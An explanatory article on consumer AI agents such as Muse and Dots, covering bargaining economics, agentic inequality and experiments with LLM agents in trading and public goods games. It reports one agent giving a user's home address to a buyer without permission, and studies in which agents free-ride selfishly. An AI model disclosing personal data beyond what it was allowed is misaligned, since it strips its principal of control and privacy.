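# Personal AI agents: collective outcomes and fairness when everyone has one

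## What a personal AI agent does and how its results are judged

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as searching, negotiating or buying, without approval of each step. That person is its principal, the legal term for someone represented by an agent such as a broker or an attorney. To buy a television, for example, a personal agent opens the shops' websites, compares what they stock and puts the order together, while a chatbot can give advice but leaves the shopping to the person. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents more generally as systems that pursue complex goals with significant autonomy, taking in their surroundings, planning, and carrying out multi-step tasks, often with software tools.

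In the autumn of 2026, Meta released a personal AI agent for consumers called Muse, and OpenAI released one called Dots. Once millions of people have agents, the seller may have one as well as the buyer, and so may everyone else looking for the same apartment. An agent can then serve the person it acts for well and still leave people as a group no better off, or worse off.

### Instructions, access and decisions

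A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. With Meta's Muse, users do this by sending a message in its own app or in WhatsApp (*Introducing Muse*, Meta, 2026). The goal can be a single errand or a standing assignment. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of an apartment hunter who supplies a budget and a list of must-haves and leaves the Dot to check listings. Agents can also use information that wasn't given as an instruction. Muse, for example, stores details that a user mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted.

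What an agent can do depends on what its principal gives it access to, such as an inbox, a calendar, saved passwords, a payment card, or perhaps a bank account. Each Muse and each Dot runs on its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, that a second agent called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet, and that the principal decides whether Muse may only read email or also send it. These safeguards may not always work as Meta describes. One user told the American public broadcaster NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission (*AI agents can save you money*, 2026). The bank Wells Fargo has changed its terms so that customers who give an agent their login are solely responsible for whatever it does.

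Both companies require the principal's approval for a purchase, and Meta also requires it before Muse sends an email. The agent still decides a good deal alone, including which sites to open, which offers to discard, what to look for next and when to interrupt the principal. A principal who approves a purchase usually sees the offer the agent selected but not the ones it passed over, so much of the important judgement happens before approval.

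### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose someone asks Muse for a television of a certain size for at most $600. Muse opens a browser on its cloud computer, searches the shops and fills in their forms. If nothing fits, it can watch prices for weeks and send an alert when one drops below the limit. When it finds a suitable television, it asks the principal whether to buy it. If the principal agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the shop never receives the real one. A Dot works in much the same way. With permission, it logs in to the shop using a password from the principal's password manager, and in the United States it can check out through ChatGPT Wallet.

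An agent can keep working after a purchase. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, told NPR about a similar experience. He had asked Muse only to clear out old emails, but it found a receipt for a pair of dress shirts, at about $70, and a later advertisement from the same store with a lower price. The store refused to match the lower price. Muse then suggested how to word a request for a one-time exception, Lindsey sent it, and the store refunded $54.11.

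For now, the agent mostly works through web pages that shops built for human visitors. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta is developing a standard with Shopify and Walmart, the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let a customer's agent deal directly with the business's agent instead.

### Products, prices and users in late 2026

Muse became available in the United States on 8 September 2026. It is free for most uses, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200.

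People who set up an agent don't necessarily rely on it. Zuckerberg said a quarter of the people who had adopted Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from the first weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

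OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, at first for individuals on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported a new $500 monthly plan at the same time. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Before the entry price fell, OpenAI had begun sending different tasks to different models, some of them much cheaper than its best, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers at that date, according to *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). That figure roughly indicates how many people could easily get a Dot, but not how many use one.

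Visits by agents to retailers' sites grew 47% on Black Friday, while visits by human shoppers grew 28%, according to the web-security company DataDome, cited by NPR. These growth rates don't measure agents' share of the visits. Surveys suggest that shoppers are growing more comfortable with agents but would still rather make the final purchase themselves.

### The size of the gain and its division

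Lindsey gained $54.11 and the store lost the same amount. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether we judge a deal by its total gain or by how the parties divide that gain.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. These limits are their reservation prices. The $30 difference is the surplus, or gain from the trade. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, which always add up to 30.

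| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $45 | $5 | $25 | $30 |
| Sale at $65 | $25 | $5 | $30 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Moving the price from $45 to $65 transfers surplus from the buyer to the seller without changing the total. If the deal fails, or the buyer and seller never find each other, the whole $30 is lost. An agent that searches well can therefore benefit both sides by helping them find each other.

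Many of the benefits that the companies advertise are largely transfers from one party to another. Meta mentions selling a car for more and lowering a bill. The car's buyer pays the extra, and if that buyer also has a good agent, the two cannot both get a better price than they would otherwise have reached. In OpenAI's example of a refund on a television, the money comes from the shop. OpenAI's other examples, an apartment that suits the tenant better than any they would have found alone and a volunteer rota without clashes, can leave someone better off at nobody's expense.

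The two questions are separate in principle, but bargaining harder over the division can shrink the total. Suppose the bicycle would normally sell for $50, so that the seller gains $10 and the buyer $20. The seller then switches to a tougher agent that holds out for $60, and a quarter of these negotiations fail. The seller has reason to keep the tougher agent, because the seller's average gain rises from $10 to $15 (three quarters of $20). But the buyer's average gain falls from $20 to $7.50, and the total falls from $30 to $22.50.

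The size of the surplus cannot settle whether an outcome is fair. A dollar of surplus counts the same whoever receives it, and what people would pay depends partly on how wealthy they are. A transfer from a rich seller to a poor buyer adds nothing to the total, though many people would call it an improvement.

### Effects on people outside the deal

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. Suppose an agent reserves tables at several restaurants for Friday so that its principal can choose at the last minute. This flexibility is worth $5 to the principal, but other diners find the restaurants full and lose a total of $8.

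If every diner's agent reserves spare tables, each diner gains $5 from their own reservations and loses $8 from everyone else's, a net loss of $3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. It is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice, because a diner who alone gives up the spare tables loses the $5 and still bears the $8. An equilibrium can therefore leave everyone worse off, and more obedient or more capable agents will not by themselves move people out of it.

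### Availability, quality and quantity

The agents so far have differed little, except for the bicycle seller's. Sharp and colleagues use the term agentic inequality for differences in power, opportunity and results that come from unequal access to agents or from unequal agents. They divide it into three dimensions.

Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. Sharp and colleagues distinguish access to an AI model from access to a working agent, which in October 2025 still took specialised expertise to deploy well. Free access to Muse has removed much of that obstacle in the United States and Canada. Location still matters, since Dots arrived later in Europe. Some people also choose, for ethical or practical reasons, not to use an agent.

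Quality covers what a single agent can do: its knowledge and reasoning, its speed, how reliably it completes a task, and which tools and data it can use. Sharp and colleagues add disposition, an agent's tendency to behave in certain ways. The value of a disposition depends on the setting, so aggressiveness may help an agent haggle over a price but do harm in customer service. Quality may also depend on what users pay, since Meta plans to charge Muse users who want more advanced models or more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use.

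Quantity is how many agents a person or organisation can run. A company might run hundreds in parallel on parts of one problem, while usage charges could make that many unaffordable for an individual.

These dimensions can compound. Suppose that a basic agent has a 10% chance of finding a particular bargain, a better agent has a 30% chance, and each search is independent. Five basic agents find it 41% of the time and five better ones 83%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 42. With twenty agents each, the gap shrinks to about 12 points (88% against nearly 100%), because there is only one bargain to find. Sharp and colleagues similarly suggest that diminishing returns and falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely accessible even while the best remain better. They also point out that two people with identical agents may get different results because one is better at operating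 them.

Unequal access to agents could be more than another digital divide. Earlier tools mostly extended what a person could do, so the person's own time and attention limited the benefit. Sharp and colleagues argue that an agent is instead a delegate that pursues a goal itself, so someone who can afford more agents can pursue more goals at once. Agents also deal with each other, so one person's stronger agent may put another person at a disadvantage. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents negotiated better deals. Several workplace studies found that AI assistance helped less experienced workers catch up, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that this finding will carry over to agents, because in those studies a human was still doing the job with the tool's help.

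This contrast may be too sharp. Wealthy people have always had lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to act for them, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies tolerate large differences in access to such help. AI agents are new mainly in their price and scale, which could widen or narrow those differences. A free agent that compares prices, fills in benefit forms and disputes bills would give many people a kind of help that only some could afford before. *Agentic Inequality* is a conceptual paper and does not measure which effect is larger. It puts that measurement first on its list of future research, and Sharp and colleagues judged that agents were not yet in wide use when they wrote it.

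## How agents for everyone could leave people better off

Many trades that would benefit both sides never happen because of transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money people spend on finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The bicycle sale described earlier had a surplus of $30. Suppose the seller would need an hour to write an advertisement and answer messages, the buyer would need an hour to compare bicycles, and each values the hour at $20. The sale would then cost $40 to arrange and wouldn't be worth making. If two agents can do the same work for $2 in total, the buyer and seller have $28 to divide.

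### Cheaper trades and more patient customers

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to take over work that people now do themselves or pay a broker to do, such as comparing products and collecting quotes. They think it may matter more that people will attempt things they would otherwise have left alone. If a sink breaks, an agent could narrow down the fault, find the part, choose a plumber and book the visit. An agent loses little when an attempt fails, so it can keep trying for longer than a person would. Rothschild's comment on the same work, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, adds trades that are too small for anyone to bother with today, such as buying a single piece of content for less than a cent.

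Agents could also make customers more patient. In the standard economic models of bargaining, the side in more of a hurry gets the worse deal, and customers are often in a hurry because they negotiate in their spare time against people who do it for a living. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start early and hold many negotiations at once. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Customers also tend to have less experience, and agents could reduce that disadvantage. Most people buy a home only a few times in their lives, but an agent could draw on the records of many sales.

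Some firms profit from customers' lack of time and attention. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, describes a writer for Forbes who subscribed to the *New York Times* online in 2017 and found that he could cancel only by telephone. He kept paying until a thief stole his credit card and he had to cancel it. Other firms reveal a fee on the payment page, after the customer has already put time into the purchase. Firms can also hide terms in contracts, because hardly anyone reads them. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, which found that only 0.1–0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even one second. An agent can read the contract, add up the fees before the customer commits, and handle the cancellation.

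The economist Peter Diamond showed that even small search costs can raise prices a good deal. Suppose every shop charges $50 for a kettle and checking another shop takes time that a customer values at $2. A shop can then charge $51 without losing anyone, because going elsewhere would save only $1. Every other shop can do the same, and once they all charge $51, each can go to $52. Under Diamond's assumptions, this continues until the price reaches what a monopolist would charge. If agents bring the cost of checking close to zero, the first shop to raise its price loses its customers.

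Much of this gain is a transfer from firms to their customers, but the total can also grow, because more people buy the kettle at a lower price. Shahidi and colleagues also expect firms that can no longer profit from customers' mistakes to work harder on improving their products. They don't treat this as certain. Many economists predicted that the internet would make prices for the same product converge, but this largely failed to happen. Firms may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare, and job applications that take little effort to send can swamp employers.

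### Coase's argument about harm to others

The trades so far involve two willing parties, but the economist Ronald Coase applied similar reasoning to externalities such as noise and smoke. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses an 1879 English court case in which a doctor had built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen. The noise of the confectioner's machinery kept the doctor from listening to patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that silencing the machinery harms the confectioner just as the noise harms the doctor, so economists should ask which harm is greater instead of asking, as they usually had, how to restrain whoever causes the harm. If the doctor and the confectioner could bargain at no cost, he argued, they would settle on the less harmful outcome themselves, whichever way the court ruled.

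Suppose Ana's evening drumming is worth $50 a week to her, and quiet evenings are worth $80 a week to her neighbour Ben. If the law lets Ana drum, Ben can offer her $65 a week to stop, which leaves both better off. If the law gives Ben a right to quiet, Ana would have to pay him at least $80 a week to drum, which is more than drumming is worth to her, so the evenings are quiet under either rule.

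| Rule | What happens | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana may drum, and they cannot bargain | Drumming | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Ana may drum, and they can bargain | Ben pays $65 for quiet | $65 | $15 | $80 |
| Ben has a right to quiet | Quiet, with no payment | $0 | $80 | $80 |

If drumming had been worth $100 to Ana, she would have kept drumming under either rule, and the only effect of Ben's right would have been that she had to pay him.

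The rule doesn't affect the noise because turning down money is also a cost. Once Ben has offered $65, each week of drumming costs Ana $65. Coase's example was cattle that stray onto a neighbour's farm. If a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops, its owner either pays the farmer $3 in damages or forgoes the $3 that the farmer would have paid to keep the herd at two. The owner has the same reason to limit the herd in both cases.

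All this depends on cheap bargaining. The agreement between Ana and Ben adds $30 a week to the total, so if reaching it and checking that Ana keeps to it costs more than $30 a week, the drumming continues. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". He thought government regulation might well do better than private deals for factory smoke, which affects many people.

### Krier's proposal for bargaining through agents

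*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes that personal agents could do this bargaining for almost nothing. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price of any diesel truck using their street. The truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $4 and the households on the street ask for $6 in total, the truck takes the detour, but if they ask for $1, the driver pays and uses the street. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the agents could drop their price to zero.

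Krier prefers this to regulation mainly because it could take more of people's individual circumstances into account. An official who bans trucks from the street cannot know how much each household minds the fumes at each hour, or how urgent each delivery is, so the ban treats every trip alike. An agent that has learned its principal's habits could put a price on such details. Agents could also help large, unorganised groups. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the increase.

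In this scheme, the state still defines who owns what, enforces the agreements, and forbids dangers that no payment could make acceptable, such as the release of a deadly pathogen. For some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have agents vote on equal terms instead of bidding. The essay describes how such a system might work but doesn't test it. Obadia (2026) also supports the idea, writing in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these transaction costs.

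### Legal rights and wealth

Ana gets $65 a week if the law lets her drum and nothing if it doesn't. Making bargaining easier doesn't reduce this difference. Any payment between $50 and $80 would have produced the same quiet evenings, and Coase wrote that the amount in such cases depends on the "shrewdness" of the bargainers, so a better agent might get Ana $78 instead of $65.

A person with a right to cause harm can also threaten to use it to get money. Someone who doesn't care for drumming could buy a drum kit just so that Ben will pay for silence. Coase saw that a cattle owner might enlarge the herd to extract more money from the farmer, but he regarded this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that wouldn't affect the size of the herd in the long run. The farmer could still end up paying more. If agents make such deals easier to strike, they may also make it easier to find people to threaten.

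If Ben is short of money, the law can also affect whether Ana drums. Suppose he would still want $80 to give up quiet evenings but can pay no more than $40 for them. If Ana has the right to drum, Ben can't match the $50 that drumming is worth to her, so she drums. If Ben has the right to quiet, Ana won't pay $80, so she doesn't drum. Both outcomes are efficient, in the sense that no further deal would suit both Ana and Ben, so we can't use efficiency to decide which is better.

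Krier accepts this point and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to acquire it, which favours whoever starts with the right. Krier calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and would start from the rights in existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and have governments or charities supply basic agents to people who cannot afford one. Disputes about who should pay whom would then still be settled politically, and agents would carry out the decisions.

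### What bargainers hide from each other

Ana and Ben also face a problem that neither the law nor their incomes would solve. Ben doesn't know that Ana would stop for $50, and she has good reason to claim that she wouldn't stop for less than $75. If they both exaggerate enough, they will fail to agree on a deal that would have suited them both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can avoid such failures. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single object that they cannot split, and it rests on these conditions:

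- Each knows only their own reservation price and regards the other's as a random draw, independent of their own, from a range in which every value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand whether a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both are risk-neutral, which means that they care about their average gain in money and not about its variability.
- Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

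No procedure can then ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their reservation prices and arranges a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. Buyers will understate theirs if it affects what they pay, so the mediator charges them the seller's price instead. Sellers will likewise overstate theirs if it affects what they receive, so the mediator pays them the buyer's price. Both sides can now safely tell the truth. But if the seller's reservation price is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and the mediator is $20 short. The sale creates only $20 of value, but keeping both sides honest requires giving each of them $20.

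Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case where both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If the range runs from $0 to $100, an outsider would have to contribute an average of $16.67 each time a buyer and seller meet, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. In one simple procedure that does this well, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of their limit, and a buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of theirs. With limits of $40 and $60, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they miss a trade worth $20.

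The theorem already assumes that both bargainers are perfectly rational, so making AI agents more intelligent doesn't get round it. An agent could reveal its principal's true limit, but principals who tell their agents to shade that limit in their favour would do better, at least as long as the other side's agent is honest.

The loss is limited, though. In the example, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss need not exceed half the possible gain if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. The theorem also doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. When everyone knows that the bicycle's seller would take $40 and that any buyer would pay $70, a fixed price of $55 always works. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt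 and Pycia, 2014) found that trade can be fully efficient when people's willingness to pay depends on their wealth, which the original theorem rules out. Competition also helps. The same paper reviews several earlier results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

Agents may help most here by finding more possible partners. That helps someone buying a used bicycle, which many people sell, much more than it helps Ben, who has only one neighbour with a drum kit. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could also make some information safer to exchange. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will conclude. If all applicants commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows, the employer can no longer infer anything about an applicant from the question.

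### Holdouts and large groups

Krier's most ambitious examples need many people to agree at once. Suppose a developer would gain $1 million from a building that would cost each of 20 households $30,000 in lost light and views. The households' losses add up to $600,000, which leaves $400,000 to share. But if all 20 have to agree, each can block the project and has reason to hold out for a larger part of the $400,000. If every household asks for $55,000, the total is $1.1 million and the developer drops the project. When residents instead have to pay a factory to stop polluting, each would like the others to pay.

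Krier proposes a voluntary "bargaining club" to deal with holdouts. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that households have no reason to exaggerate, because doing so can make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price. But that is true only if a household's own entry cannot change the common price. Suppose the price is the lowest that all 20 households would accept. A household that enters $45,000 instead of $30,000 then raises everyone's payment to $45,000, and the developer still agrees to the $900,000 total. Setting the price in advance would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but then a single household whose true minimum is higher could stop a project worth far more than it costs.

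Krier suggests that people who persistently name absurd prices pay a tax on the price they name. At 1% a year, for example, someone who values their home at $10 million to block a development would owe $100,000 annually. A group that vetoes a project might also have to compensate those who would have benefited from it. These measures could work, but they are no longer voluntary. The tax would also fall on people who name a high price honestly, because they love their home.

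Large groups can fail to trade even when nobody holds out. Imas and Krishnan gave each of a number of AI agents one good and had it look for a different one, with one action per agent in each round. Two agents could barter without trouble, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the trades succeeded. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Imas and Krishnan then let the agents issue IOUs, but these never developed into a kind of money. When the researchers set up an exchange where agents could bid and offer for money, every agent got what it wanted. Newer models might do better at barter, but these agents could already talk to each other with almost no effort, and the larger groups traded successfully only after someone had built them a market.

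### An experiment with an advisor, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help raises the total gain when people bargain in groups. The 243 people who completed the experiment, all recruited online, played in 81 groups of three. Each player received chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade. Players earned a bonus, $4.50 on average, based on how much they increased the value of their chips.

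Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and they couldn't see whether the others were using it.

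Zhu and colleagues measured a group's surplus as a share of the most it could have gained if everyone's values had been public. Groups without AI had reached 53.7% in an earlier study of the same game. Simulated groups of three AI agents reached 59.5%, so they still missed about two fifths of the possible gain.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group surplus, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
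| Share of offers made with AI help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers with AI help | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers without it | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |

Only access to the delegate raised group surplus significantly, and the evidence for that is weak. If the delegate had no effect, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance (the *p*-value) would be 0.033. After Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimate is also suspiciously large, because players used the delegate for only about half their offers, yet their groups outperformed the human groups by more than groups made up entirely of AI agents did.

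Players who had access to the delegate but never used it to make an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than the people in their own games who did use it. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delegate making better offers, which benefited everyone, including those who bargained for themselves. This would ease the fear that agents will exploit people who don't have one, but the result narrowly missed significance before correction (*p* = 0.054) and clearly missed it afterwards (0.16). Zhu and colleagues also point out that the players who chose not to use the delegate may have been good bargainers already. In the advisor games, where there were about as many good AI offers, players who made all their own offers did no better than players in the earlier study.

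Zhu and colleagues think the delegate had an advantage because its offers went out unaltered, while the advisor's and coach's suggestions passed through what they call a human filter. People tended to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value. Players who consulted the advisor changed 29% of its proposed offers, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only 31% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck with their first decision 96% of the time.

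This explanation fits the coach better than the advisor. Players left most of the advisor's offers unchanged, and those offers led to about as many accepted trades as the delegate's, with nearly the same value (3.20 against 3.29). The advisor games fell behind because the offers players made alone were worth less than in the delegate games (2.68 against 3.11). Human filtering of the AI's suggestions doesn't directly explain that gap. It could come from players imitating the delegate's offers or, again, from better bargainers choosing to play for themselves.

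The preference for the advisor is much clearer, with 44% of players choosing it for a future game, 19% the delegate and 21% no AI at all. Many who chose the advisor said they liked to stay in control. They may also have underrated the delegate, since the instructions didn't mention that the AI was better at the game than most people. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts alone unless its principal vetoes the move within a set time. Muse and Dots are more cautious about purchases and wait for approval.

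The design of the game may also have favoured the delegate. The AI took about 10 seconds to respond and players had 60 seconds per turn, which left users of the advisor and the coach less time to think. Nobody knew when they were dealing with an AI, and people who did know might have trusted its offers less. The players were strangers in a single short session. Between colleagues or neighbours, the small and even swaps that cost these groups money might have built trust that helped them later. Everyone in a game had access to the same AI, so the results don't show what happens when one person's agent is better than another's.

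## When agents that serve each person harm the group

In the chip-trading experiment, a swap needed both sides' consent, so an agent that found good trades for its principal usually helped someone else too. But many decisions don't need anyone else's consent. The diners, for example, could each book spare reservations without asking the others, and these bookings left every diner worse off. Economists study such social dilemmas with the public goods game, which also shows why these dilemmas tend to be worse in larger groups.

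### Loyal agents in a public goods game

Suppose four neighbours share a private road. Each has $1, which their agent can either keep or pay into a repair fund. Each dollar paid in buys repairs worth $2 to the group, and all four benefit equally whether or not they paid. In general, if *c* of *n* neighbours pay and each dollar buys repairs worth *k* dollars to the group, each neighbour ends up with *c* × *k* ÷ *n* dollars in benefits, plus $1 if they kept theirs. In this example, *n* is 4 and *k* is 2.

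| Neighbours who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.00 | – | $8 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $7 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $6 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $5 |
| 0 | – | $1.00 | $4 |

A neighbour who contributes $1 gets back 50 cents (*k* ÷ *n*), and the other three share $1.50. Each neighbour is therefore 50 cents better off keeping the dollar, whatever the others do. An agent that acts only to maximise its principal's money will keep it, and if all four agents do so, each neighbour gets $1 instead of the $2 they would get if everyone contributed.

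With 64 neighbours, full contribution would still give everyone $2, but a contributor gets back only about 3 cents of each dollar they put in. Free-riding also becomes harder to deter. If four neighbours play repeatedly, one free-rider cuts what each of the others gets from $2 to $1.50, and they may respond by withholding their own money. In a group of 64, one free-rider costs each of the others about 3 cents, and anyone who withholds money in response mostly hurts people who did contribute.

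Current AI models tend to choose selfishly in social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four such dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. When the models played once and could not make agreements, five of the six almost always made the selfish choice. The exception was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and even it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. In the earlier experiments that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reviews, people usually start by contributing a good deal and then contribute less as the rounds go on. Delegating such decisions to agents could therefore remove some of the goodwill that people bring to a first encounter.

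### A simulation with 512 users

Repeated play gives even a selfish agent some reason to cooperate, since the others may respond to what it does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested how much cooperation this produces in large groups. They had three inexpensive large language models (LLMs) write strategies for games of 20 rounds. In half the prompts, they asked for a strategy that was "selfish", or a synonym such as "opportunistic", and in the other half for one that was "collective", or a synonym such as "altruistic". The model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. For each game, they collected 512 programs per model and type of instruction, or 9,216 across all games. The programs could react to earlier rounds, but they received only the number of players who had cooperated, not their identities.

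The three games pose the dilemma in different ways:

- **Public goods:** the game described above, with *k* = 2.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players contribute to preventing a disaster. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point either way.
- **Common resource:** players harvest from a shared stock, such as a forest. If everyone holds back, it regrows fully, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

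Willis and colleagues scored each group's total from 0% (the lowest possible in that game) to 100% (the highest). They first mixed selfish and collective programs from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Total collapses when the collective share falls to about 40% | High total with about 40% collective programs | High total at every group size if all are collective; selfish majorities do worse as groups grow |
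| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Good total even if all are selfish | High total with about 50% | Good total in any group of 4; only 50% in groups of 64 even if all are collective |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collapses at about 40%; selfish majorities come close to the lowest possible total | High total with about 45% | Same pattern as Claude |

The models evidently interpreted the instructions differently. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely than the others to cooperate in the first round, which seems to be why they did well together in the public goods game. But its collective programs were the least cooperative of the three. In a four-player public goods game, a typical one contributed only if all three opponents had just done so, while Claude's and GPT's usually contributed if at least one had. Two people who give the same instruction to different agents may therefore affect their neighbours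 quite differently.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change agents. Each user had one of the three models and either a selfish or a collective instruction, and played in random groups of 4 or 64. Once everyone had played four games, each user compared earnings with one other random user and sometimes copied that user's model and instruction. The probability of copying was 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other user's lead in earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal earnings gave a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.2 gave 55%. Higher earnings therefore gave an agent only a slight advantage each time, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

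| | Total, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the road example, a score of 4% would mean that each neighbour gets $1.04 instead of $2. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24%. That group would score above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when contributions fall one short of the threshold and are wasted. The most common choice in both games was GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction, which 65% of users picked in the large public goods groups and 80% in the large collective risk groups.

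Small groups probably did better because chance sometimes puts only collective agents in the same group. If half of all users have collective agents, one in 16 random groups of four will have only collective agents. These groups earn more, which gives others a reason to copy their members. A random group of 64 almost never has only collective agents, so nearly all collective agents in groups that size contribute alongside free-riders who earn more than they do.

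Selfish instructions did not always harm the group, though. In the common resource game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up with a selfish Gemini agent, and the total was still 91% of the maximum. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of selfish Gemini agents rose to 87% and the total to 94%. In small groups, these agents apparently held back enough to preserve the resource. In groups of 64, the total was only 1% to 26% of the maximum at every sensitivity they tried.

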